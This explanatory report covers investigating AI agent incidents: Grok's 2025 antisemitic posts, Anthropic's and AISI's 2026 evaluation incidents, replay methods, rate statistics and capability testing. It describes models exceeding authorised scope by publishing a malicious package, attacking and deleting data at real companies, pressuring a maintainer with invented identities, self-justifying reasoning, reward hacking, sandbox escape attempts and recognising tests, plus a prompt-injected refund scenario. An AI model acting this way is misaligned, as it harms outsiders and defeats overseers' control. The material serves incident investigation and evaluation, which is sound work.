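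The calculation also assumes that only one of the explanations is true. If the model is unusually easy to trick, the planted text and the model are both at fault, but the failure still won't recur in replays with the text removed. The engineers can check for this by planting a different, harmless instruction and seeing whether the agent follows it.

### Grok's posts in July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to make this kind of diagnosis in public, for a deployed system. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic comments on the social network X and invoked Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced the posts to an update that it had made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day, when xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot on X.

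xAI said that the update had brought back old instructions and that the underlying language model was not the cause. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that the update made Grok draw on existing posts by X users, including extremist ones. One of the old instructions told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI said that it had identified the responsible lines through ablations, tests that remove part of a system to see whether its behaviour changes. It then deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

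The ablations mattered because more than one change fitted the timing. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, a PolitiFact fact-check published on 10 July, Czopek (2025) pointed to a different instruction. xAI had updated Grok's public prompt over the 4 July weekend, instructing it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". An outsider with only the dates and the public prompt would naturally have blamed this line. Czopek also thought that Grok's training and the material it aggregated had probably played a part.

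Musk gave different explanations of the problem within a few days. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which suggests that users misused the model and that it complied too readily. On 12 July, in a post quoted by Maginative, he said he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's extremes through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

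These statements are compatible with xAI's account if the old instructions triggered a weakness that was already in the model. An ablation can show that Grok needed those lines to produce the posts, but not why an instruction to be blunt led to praise of Hitler when it might have led only to rudeness. Giving the same instructions and X posts to another company's model would have helped answer that. Deleting the lines was still the right first response, since xAI could do it in hours, much faster than it could retrain a model.

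### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

Anthropic's 2026 incidents happened in testing, and the company changed its mind about them. Four of its Claude models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and find hidden text. One outside partner had built all the exercises, and a misconfiguration left them online although the prompts said they were offline. The prompts didn't say which systems were in scope, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products, as is standard in such tests.

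- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7, in four separate runs, attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target. In one run it downloaded user data and deleted an account.
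- An internal research model lost its target when the exercise shut the machine down after 24 hours. It went looking for the target, broke into another organisation's system, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable by accident and tried to abandon the task. The command to do so failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. After trying to reach the target by permitted means, it broke into an outside system.

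Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July and called them closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that the systems around them were simulated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, still attributed the models' internet access to the misconfiguration and said a deeper analysis was under way. By then the company had found the January incident with Opus 4.6, which its first search had missed.

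The alignment assessment Anthropic published on 9 September found two recurring misaligned behaviours. One was biased reasoning, in which a model read the evidence selectively, in ways that justified what it was doing. The other was recklessness, in which a model kept trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic conceded that its claims about what the models believed were too strong, because its only evidence was what the models had said they believed.

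The most informative test was to edit the record of the incident and rerun a model from a chosen point. Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company in about 69% of unedited reruns. When researchers added a registration record showing that the business had existed for years, the rate barely moved (67%). A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions involved reading without altering anything. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 had already written that the company was real, but it changed its behaviour when clearly told that it had no permission.

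Mythos 5 responded differently. Researchers reran it from just before it committed to publishing the package and added signs that the system was real. With these signs, it wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns either way. It abandoned its original route only when there was a line saying outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it searched for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

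Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the evidence came from real systems at about 1% of its steps. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, so the context from hundreds of earlier steps seems to have distorted its interpretation.

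The internal research model stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from the point where it decided to stop in the original transcript, so that decision is less reassuring than it looks. When researchers told the model it could abandon an impossible task without penalty, it always stopped within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

These results suggest different fixes for the models, even though all of them had been in the same faulty environment. A clear statement of scope would probably have stopped Opus 4.7, and a working exit might have been enough for the internal model. For Mythos 5, responders would want hard isolation and further training, because it had continued despite every hint that fell short of an explicit statement.

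Comparing models in one scenario gives further evidence that the environment was only part of the problem. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The gap between models is more informative than the rates, because the automated tester was trying to provoke harm. The models that acted harmfully had also written that the situation was in some way fake, which was true in these tests.

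A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute supports the same conclusion. The institute deliberately gave its test agents internet access, and Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions there too, so a misconfigured network can't explain them. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that such actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs and that investigators found no resulting harm.

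Misconfiguration remains a cause, and Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The reassessment matters because isolating a test environment does not protect a customer whose agent is supposed to have internet access. Anthropic considers the behaviours unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack and its products have extra safeguards. This is plausible, but Anthropic's own simulations give some reason for doubt. In coding tasks unrelated to hacking, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its test environment in 59% of runs.

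A close reader of the July disclosure could have suspected the models earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* used only Anthropic's first account, and it already classed the behaviour as unauthorised resource acquisition by a model that had continued after its own reasoning flagged a problem. In October, after the first explanation had been corrected, an opinion piece in TechRadar still reported that Anthropic mainly blamed harness and operational failures.

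Anthropic was investigating its own models, and it acknowledges limits in its methods. Other language models graded most of the results, and a model rerun from halfway through an attack may continue partly because the attack is already in progress. Outside confirmation would therefore be valuable. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff for an investigation of at least eight weeks.

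METR does not appear to have published its findings by early November. METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a related document on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but worked only from Anthropic's August report. METR also published a study of Anthropic's research on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that study as separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

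Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had questioned whether Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6 was sensitive enough, partly because the model might have recognised that it was being tested. That concern now looks justified, since Anthropic says its pre-release audits didn't reveal misalignment as severe as what it found later. A clean audit is therefore a poor reason to begin an investigation by assuming that the hazard is unlikely to lie in the model's own propensities.

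### The dispute over "uninstructed"

This diagnosis affects whether an event counts as a control incident, because the US agencies' definition covers only "uninstructed" actions. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, that excludes both a model with a deliberately built-in backdoor and one that follows a planted instruction.

The TechRadar contributor calls this a blind spot. When an agent breaks into an organisation's systems, the organisation sees an intrusion, whatever caused the agent to do it, and the contributor advises the organisation to report it as an intrusion.

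Critics can also point out that responders learn late whether anyone directed an action, and that outsiders may never learn it. In one case described in Anthropic (2026), an agent built on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, offered code to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. After a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him. Anthropic treats this as an example of misalignment, but the maintainer had only the attack to go on and couldn't have told whether a person had ordered it.

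In TechRadar's *'Calling an AI agent "rogue" is a dangerous way of deflecting blame'* (2026), Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable argues that a model that behaves unpredictably is almost always doing what its developers optimised it to do, through a shortcut they failed to anticipate. He would hold developers responsible for the model's limits and deployers for the permissions they grant. On this view, calling an agent "rogue" could give both of them an excuse.

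Defenders of the distinction need it to choose a remedy. Eurasia Review argues that different causes may require different investigations even when the results look alike. If the retailer's agent obeyed a planted paragraph, the retailer should remove the paragraph and find out who wrote it. If nobody directed the agent, there is no author to look for, and every other business that uses the model needs a warning. The older definitions don't help much with the second case. Technology Policy Institute (2026), which summarised comments sent to NIST, reports that both Anthropic and Microsoft consider the existing federal definitions a poor fit for an authorised agent that causes harm.

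The defenders have the better case, as long as nobody waits for the classification before acting. "Uninstructed" is also easier to establish than critics may fear, because it depends on who directed an action, not on what the model believed or wanted. Anthropic needed six weeks to revise its view of what its models believed, but the prompt and transcript could largely show whether anyone had told Mythos 5 to publish a malicious package on the real PyPI.

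Ruling out an instruction is harder than finding one, because responders have to check everything the agent read and may be unable to check for a backdoor. The retailer's second report could therefore state "no instruction found in the 20 conversations read so far, 392 still to read". The engineers could restore the approval rule while responders read the rest.

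## Reproducing the behaviour and estimating how often it occurs

The retailer's engineers have so far used replays to tell one cause from another, but they can also use replays to estimate how often the agent would issue an unjustified refund if it were put back into service. Reproducing the behaviour once shows that it wasn't a freak event, but a business that answers thousands of emails a day also needs to know how often it would happen.

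### How to run a replay

A careful replay takes six steps.

1. Rebuild the recorded conditions in isolation: the same model version, system prompt, harness, memory and sampling settings, with stand-ins for the payment system and the mailbox.
2. Load the transcript up to the point just before the harmful action. For a refund, that is after the agent has read the email and the returns policy but before it sends the refund command.
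3. Write down what will count as a recurrence, so that nobody adjusts the definition after seeing the results.
4. Let the model continue from this point at least 50 times without editing anything. The share of runs in which the behaviour recurs is the baseline.
5. Change one element, such as the prompt, a tool, the model version or a safeguard, and repeat the same number of runs.
6. Repeat the most informative comparisons from the start of the conversation.

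If the behaviour never recurs at baseline, the edits in step 5 can't show what prevents it. Either the behaviour is rare or the engineers have failed to restore a condition that contributed to it.

A replay needs stricter isolation than an ordinary software test, because an agent that caused an incident may do the same thing again. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a related problem in July 2026, according to its *Incident Report*. Its agents did not break out of the virtual machines in which it tested them, but they reached real people through the internet connection that AISI had left open for downloading tools. The retailer's replay needs one outside connection, to the provider that hosts the model. The engineers should block all other connections and use credentials that work only in the copy.

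The stand-ins for the tools are harder to get right. A transcript contains only the tool outputs that the agent received at the time, so if the agent looks up a different order in the replay, there is no recorded output to return. Anthropic dealt with this in its reruns by having another Claude model invent the tool outputs, and acknowledges that invented outputs may cause unrepresentative behaviour. Looking only at the model's next action avoids the problem but doesn't show what the model would have done afterwards. The retailer could instead connect the agent to a test copy of its order system.

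Results also depend on where the replay resumes. Anthropic reran Claude Mythos 5 from two points only nine actions apart, both before it had committed to publishing its malicious package. From the earlier point, the model took actions outside its test environment in roughly 74% to 89% of reruns, depending on the evidence it saw. From the later point, it did so in about 45%.

Resuming a run from a late point takes little compute, but the model may continue the behaviour partly because it has already started. Anthropic measured this effect by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the latest message, 55% when one of its own turns followed, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A retailer that repairs its agent by adding a line to the system prompt should therefore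 test the line in both short and long conversations.

### Changing the model or the safeguards

Rerunning an incident with a different model can show whether an upgrade would help. Anthropic took the transcripts of three of its incidents and had nine models each choose the next action at a critical point. In the Mythos 5 transcript, the newer Opus 5 declined to proceed in every rerun, whereas Mythos 5 declined in about 23%. In the transcript of the internal research model, however, Opus 5 almost never declined. A team that had tested only the Mythos 5 transcript would have concluded that upgrading fixed the problem completely.

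Anthropic points out that these comparisons are weak because the replacement model takes only one turn, continuing work that a different model began. To find out what the replacement model would do by itself, responders have to run it from the start of the task.

Engineers can test safeguards on recorded actions in a similar way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, has an "auto mode" with a classifier that checks each action before it runs. Anthropic found that this classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. In a small number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack when blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again. Because a persistent agent gets more attempts, the percentage of actions a safeguard would have blocked doesn't fully show how well it would stop an attack.

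Changing a tool may help the retailer more than changing the model. The engineers could replace the refund command with one that requires a clerk's approval, then rerun the same conversations. If the agent still falsely tells customers that their parcels have arrived, the change has stopped only the payments.

### Testing whether the behaviour generalises

Once the engineers can reproduce one refund reliably, they still don't know whether the agent overpays only for this email, for any email that uses the same trick, or for anyone who tells a sad enough story. To find out, they need variants that keep the suspected cause but change everything else, and variants that remove only the suspected cause.

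For the first group, they could change the customer's name, the product, the language and the amount, and reword the trick phrase. They could also test whether the phrase makes the agent do other things, such as change a delivery address or give out a discount code. If it does, the hazard extends well beyond refunds. For the second group, they could keep the angry tone and the missing parcel but delete the phrase.

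The engineers should report each variant separately. If they run ten variants 30 times each, and the agent overpays nine times on one variant and never on the others, the average overpayment rate is 3%. But a fraudster who finds that variant will succeed about 30% of the time.

Anthropic's simulated scenarios show that a behaviour can generalise unevenly across settings, which a single score for "recklessness" would have hidden. Mythos 5.1 committed a severely harmful action in about a third of the simulated hacking exercises but never tried to break out of its test environment in coding tasks. Sonnet 4.6 committed severely harmful actions in fewer of the hacking exercises (27%), but it tried to break out in 70% of the coding tasks, more than any other model.

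Anthropic also built a simplified copy of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. None of its production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) did so in 38% of runs. Without this positive control, the production models' result could have meant that the scenario was incapable of provoking an attack. The retailer can easily add a positive control by rerunning the faulty version of its agent alongside the repaired one. If neither version overpays, the test is probably broken.

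### How many runs are enough

A clean series of runs sets an upper limit on the rate. If the behaviour occurs at rate *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

The 3 in 3/*n* comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, there would be a more than 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in *n* runs. The same formula gives the number of runs a team needs for a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a behaviour that occurs at a known rate.

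| Clean runs | Highest rate not ruled out | Events a day at that rate, with a million runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 100,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 100 |

A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs to observe at least once with 95% probability, yet a service with a million runs a day would produce about 100 cases daily. For a small shop with 200 conversations a day, 300 replays without a wrong payment might be reassuring enough, since they suggest a rate of at most about two wrong payments a day.

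Replaying a short email exchange 30,000 times is affordable, but long agent tasks cost far more. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in one of AISI's hacking tests, the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 and 30,000 runs about $5 million. This expense is the main practical reason to resume from just before the harmful action, where each run is short and the behaviour is likely to be common.

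Rerunning a test until it comes out clean undermines the calculation. Suppose the agent overpays in 5% of replays and the engineers run batches of 20, changing the wording of the prompt after every batch with a failure. Even if none of the changes has any effect, each batch has a 36% chance of being clean, so the chance of at least one clean batch in five attempts is 89%. After a clean batch, the engineers would believe that their last change had worked. They can guard against this mistake by running a new, larger batch after the first clean one.

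A common mistake is to run the same conversation 300 times and treat the result as a rate for the whole service, when it only shows how the agent treats that conversation. To learn about customers in general, the engineers need many different conversations drawn at random from the logs. One run of each of 300 emails is more informative than ten runs of each of 30. AISI has published a statistical method called HiBayES for test results with a layered structure, such as repeated runs of each email.

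### AISI's tests of July 2026

AISI's July incident shows how much can go wrong when turning a count into a rate. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking skills, using a total of 122 runs across seven models. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

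Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4.5% to 14.4% (using Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions). But they weren't independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, explaining how to reuse the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. If this made the 122 runs equivalent to 61 independent ones, the interval would widen to 3.6% to 17.8%. Counting the 19 actions instead of the 10 runs would be even worse, since most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

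The overall rate of 8.2% also combines models that behaved very differently. Mythos 5 took 17 of the unsanctioned actions, spread over 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The overall rate would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, or about nine runs each. Nine runs without an unsanctioned action rule out only rates above about 28%.

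None of these figures measures how often deployed products behave this way. AISI had told the agents to attack something, given them open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking. The models aren't sold in this configuration. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe the task had no solution within the rules, although some agents misbehaved with correct instructions too. OpenAI says the prompt named several systems as out of scope but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other conditions.

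The incident still shows that two models, in this configuration, would act against real outsiders without being told to. One confirmed case is enough to establish this, even if the behaviour never appears in runs elsewhere.

### Several rates for the same model

AISI later rebuilt the situation as a simulation to compare models without endangering anyone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. In such an attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that others will install. AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers. When it rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed these attacks.

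Astra's behaviour depended partly on how the harness answered its questions. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The attack rate might have been much lower if a person had answered "no". Responders who replay an incident should therefore check how the harness answers questions and test a refusal as one of their variants.

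OpenAI's own test ranked the same two models in the opposite order. OpenAI used lessons from the Hugging Face incident to build an evaluation of whether a model exceeds its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded that scope in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The security company Socket's post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* objects that OpenAI's launch announcement gave these figures but left out outside testers' less flattering findings, which appear in the accompanying system card.

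Both results may be accurate. OpenAI based its test on an incident it had already studied, and Astra's training may have covered similar situations. If so, a good score on that test would be weak evidence of how Astra behaves in unfamiliar situations. AISI's result is more useful for assessing Astra's hazards because it provides a scenario in which the model causes harm.

A further figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from AISI's ordinary hacking tests. AISI counted as cheating any out-of-scope or prohibited action that a model took to achieve the task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. The four rates for GPT-5.6 Sol are:

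| What the testers counted | Conditions | Share of runs | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned action against real outsiders | Live internet, cyber classifiers off | 2.9% (1 of 35) | AISI |
| Completed supply-chain attack | Simulated internet, cyber classifiers off | 6.3% | Help Net Security |
| Attempt to cheat | AISI's cybersecurity evaluations | 12.6% | Axios |
| Going beyond the authorised target | Hard or impossible tasks, no production safeguards | 48% | OpenAI |

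The highest rate is more than 16 times the lowest. Anyone who quotes a rate for a model after an incident should say what counted as an event, what the model's task was and which safeguards were on.

### Counts from records and rates from tests

A developer can also search its records to count how often something has already happened. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The search found three incidents across six runs, because four of the runs attacked the same company. It missed a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or worse severity.

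Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Yet once Opus 4.7 had found the real company, it acted against it in about 69% of unedited reruns. The figures answer different questions. The rate in service is the product of two quantities:

rate of harm = how often the situation arises × how often the model causes harm in that situation

How often a behaviour occurs depends on how often the relevant situation arises and how often the model shows the behaviour in that situation. Records reflect the combined effect of both in the past, while a targeted test measures the second. In most of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, the model probably never encountered a real company that it could mistake for its target, so those runs provide little evidence about what it would do if it did.

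Suppose replays show that the retailer's agent pays out in 40% of conversations that contain the trick phrase, and that one in every 2,000 emails contains it. The agent then makes a wrong refund for one email in 5,000, or two a day if the retailer receives 10,000 emails. If someone posts the phrase on a forum and it starts appearing in one email in 20, the retailer will make 200 wrong refunds a day, even though the model, the harness and the safeguards haven't changed. An overall rate estimated from last month's records would now be far too low, but the 40% from the replays would still hold.

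Records have an advantage over tests because they describe events that really happened, with real users and real systems. They also contain situations that nobody would have thought to test. Anthropic says that, before these incidents, it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. But records can only give a minimum estimate of how often the behaviour occurs, since every search misses some cases.

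### Software for running the tests

Evaluation software makes it practical to run the same test hundreds of times. AISI released its framework, Inspect, as open source in 2024. Inspect handles prompts, tools and multi-turn conversations, and can use a language model to grade the results. AISI has since added a toolkit for running agents in sandboxes and released optstop, which keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. A responder with a day to test 40 variants could use optstop to avoid spending half of that day on variants whose results are already clear.

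Such software can't detect a mistake in the test itself. AISI had help from a specialist security company in building the range where GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the range's security design. According to Help Net Security, a misconfigured router still let the model pose as a machine inside the network and skip a stage of the attack. Engineers copying a retailer's refund system overnight should expect to make similar mistakes. The simplest way to find them is to read a few complete transcripts from each variant.

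The grader is another source of error. Anthropic could not check all of its model-graded results by hand, and it is most confident in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is slightly too strict will be too strict in both. Similarly, the retailer's finding that the phrase raises overpayment, measured as a rise from 2% to 40%, will probably hold with a different grader, though the 2% figure itself may change.

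Automated auditing agents invent the scenarios themselves. One model plays the users and the tools, and adjusts the situation to try to provoke bad behaviour in the model under test. Anthropic has released a version of its auditing system as Petri, and used a more elaborate internal version to recreate its 2026 incidents. An auditing agent is good at finding variants that people wouldn't think of. But its percentages measure how often a determined tester can provoke the behaviour, and Anthropic doubts that they rank the models exactly right.

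Anthropic's audits missed the severity of the problem before the incidents, but they reproduced the behaviour in most runs with Mythos 5 once the company knew what had happened. This suggests that auditing agents are currently more useful for investigating an incident, when responders can describe what they are looking for, than for ruling out unexpected problems.

### Reading the model's internal activations

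Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. A developer can examine them for signs that the model's written statements don't match its internal processing. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into a descriptive paragraph, and a "template lens", which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a particular word.

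Mythos 5 explicitly described its environment as simulated at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions indicated that the environment was real. In the template lens results, signs of doubt, such as the word "perhaps", were slightly more common in the sentences that described the environment as simulated (11.6% of positions) than in comparable sentences (8.2%), although the model had written no such words.

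This is weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't express. NLAs can produce false descriptions, and some descriptions have an innocent reading. For example, when Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether it was doing harm, some NLA descriptions of its answers included the phrase "building a justification for continuing". The model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so the phrase may only describe the text. Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive on their own, and says it trusts a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

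A researcher can pause a replay, ask the model what it is doing and check whether the answer fits its actions, but the answers can change with how the question is framed and with further questioning. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers under ordinary conditions and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note. Opus 4.7 initially said in 75% of its answers that it had permission to attack the real company. When the researchers then asked who had given it permission, it answered every time that nobody had.

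A retailer that rents access to a model can ask such questions but can't see the activations. It would have to ask the provider to examine them, and in the first days of an incident both companies would probably learn more from another 50 replays.

### Models that notice the test

AISI said the main limitation of its comparison between GPT-6 Astra and the earlier models was that Astra may have recognised the simulation. Hiding a test is difficult. In an experiment that AISI summarised in April 2026, an agent inside a sandbox identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite AISI's measures to prevent this.

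In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 seemed to behave worse when they suspected a simulation, since they did severe harm only after calling the environment one. The tests may therefore overstate what these models would do to real people, but that is little comfort if models also mistake the real internet for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards concluding that they are in a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulations. People often worry about the opposite error, in which a model behaves well because it thinks it is being examined and the test looks too reassuring. Anthropic expects this to become a bigger problem as models improve.

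The effect also varies between models. Anthropic's internal research model stopped in only 5.5% of unedited reruns. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one, and always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. Hints that the situation was real barely changed Mythos 5's behaviour. Responders therefore can't correct a test result for awareness of being tested by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

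The engineers could measure how much the agent's awareness of being tested matters by running one version of the refund test with obvious signs of a simulation and another that is as realistic as they can make it. If the agent overpays equally often in both, awareness is probably not affecting the result. If the rates differ, the retailer should report both and plan for the higher one until it knows more.

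A replay of a real incident is less likely to look like a simulation, because everything up to the resume point is genuine. The engineers should preserve as much of that as they can, replacing customers' names with plausible ones and keeping the original dates, message formats and delays, because small details can matter. Anthropic's internal research model took a real reply as a sign that it was in a simulation because the reply had arrived in 0.155 seconds, which the model judged too fast for the real internet.

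## Measuring what the model can do

Replays show how often the retailer's agent overpays, but they don't test the full extent of its capabilities. If fraudsters already have a phrase that makes the agent pay, the retailer also needs to know what else they could make it do, such as look up stored bank details or write code that opens the order system.

An incident gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. Suppose a fraudster used an AI agent to obtain refunds. The agent may have stopped there because the fraudster wanted nothing else, or because a safeguard blocked the next step. The bound also depends on the conditions during the incident. If the agent got into a system using a password that an employee had left in the order notes, the incident wouldn't show whether it could have got in without the password.

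Tests can't establish an upper bound on what a model can do. Responders can only give the model more help until its results stop improving, a process evaluators call elicitation, and assume that a determined attacker might get somewhat better results.

### How to raise the estimate

Pre-release test results are the quickest to get because developers and government institutes publish many of them. Before relying on a result, responders should check which version of the model the testers used, whether its safeguards were on and how much computation the testers allowed.

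Safeguards matter because a refusal doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares a Chinese model with American ones. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST.) The testers switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed American models, which people can use only through the developer, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. A retailer would have to ask its provider to do this. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that users can often remove the safeguards themselves. For such a model, a result without safeguards is therefore also a fair guide to what it will do for someone who misuses it.

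Better tools can also raise the estimate. AISI tracks progress in hacking with a simple harness and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for each task. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, both choices understate what models can do. AISI keeps them fixed to compare models released at different times, so the figures are useful for following a trend but are poor estimates of maximum ability.

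How much extra computation helps depends on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen et al. (2026) gave models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level math problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased the success rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points. According to The Decoder, AISI found that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an exploit. Low token limits are therefore especially likely to make evaluators underestimate a model's hacking ability.

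Responders can check whether a limit was too low by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it. Suppose a model completes 60% of the tasks with 50 million tokens and 63% with 100 million. McFadyen and colleagues express the remaining growth per tenfold increase in tokens:

growth = (63 − 60) ÷ log₁₀ 2 = 3 ÷ 0.301, or about 10 percentage points

They treat anything below 1 point as levelling off, so the result in this example should be reported as "at least 63%". In their data, all ten models that attempted a set of short hacking challenges were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

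Raising the score further soon takes many more tokens. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to scores on hacking tests. If a doubling adds 3 points, going from 63% to 75% takes four doublings, or 16 times as many tokens.

The right testing budget depends on who might use the model next. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high budgets are informative about well-resourced attackers, and results at low budgets about everyone else. Someone who wants a $90 refund won't spend $10,000 on computation to get it, but a criminal group that wants the retailer's whole customer database might.

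An attacker can also divide a budget among several separate attempts. McFadyen and colleagues found that this helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where the model's earlier changes to its environment persist, such as work in a computer system. Agents that can communicate need a separate test because they may achieve things together that none of them could alone.

### What an hour, a day and a week can tell

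Hacking is a good domain for quick tests because software can check whether an attack worked, and many attempts can run at the same time. The main limit is task length. The Decoder reports that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. A team that already has the tests and access to the model could plan roughly as follows.

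| Time | Work | What it can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour | Read earlier results for the model and try a dozen short tasks | A minimum level of ability | Whether earlier results apply to this version and harness |
| A day | Run hundreds of short tasks with safeguards off, and start several attempts at a long attack | Which skills the model has, and whether more tokens still help | How reliably it completes long attacks |
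| A week | Repeat the long attacks with larger budgets and better tools, and run other models for comparison | How the model ranks, and how often it completes a long attack | Its success against defended systems, and on tasks that take people weeks |

A day allows only one round of the longest tests, because a single attempt can take more than 15 hours.

A week can be enough for a useful comparison. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 seven days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model, and updated it about three weeks later. They could work this fast because the tests and the other models' results already existed, though they ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choice on the target,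 while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

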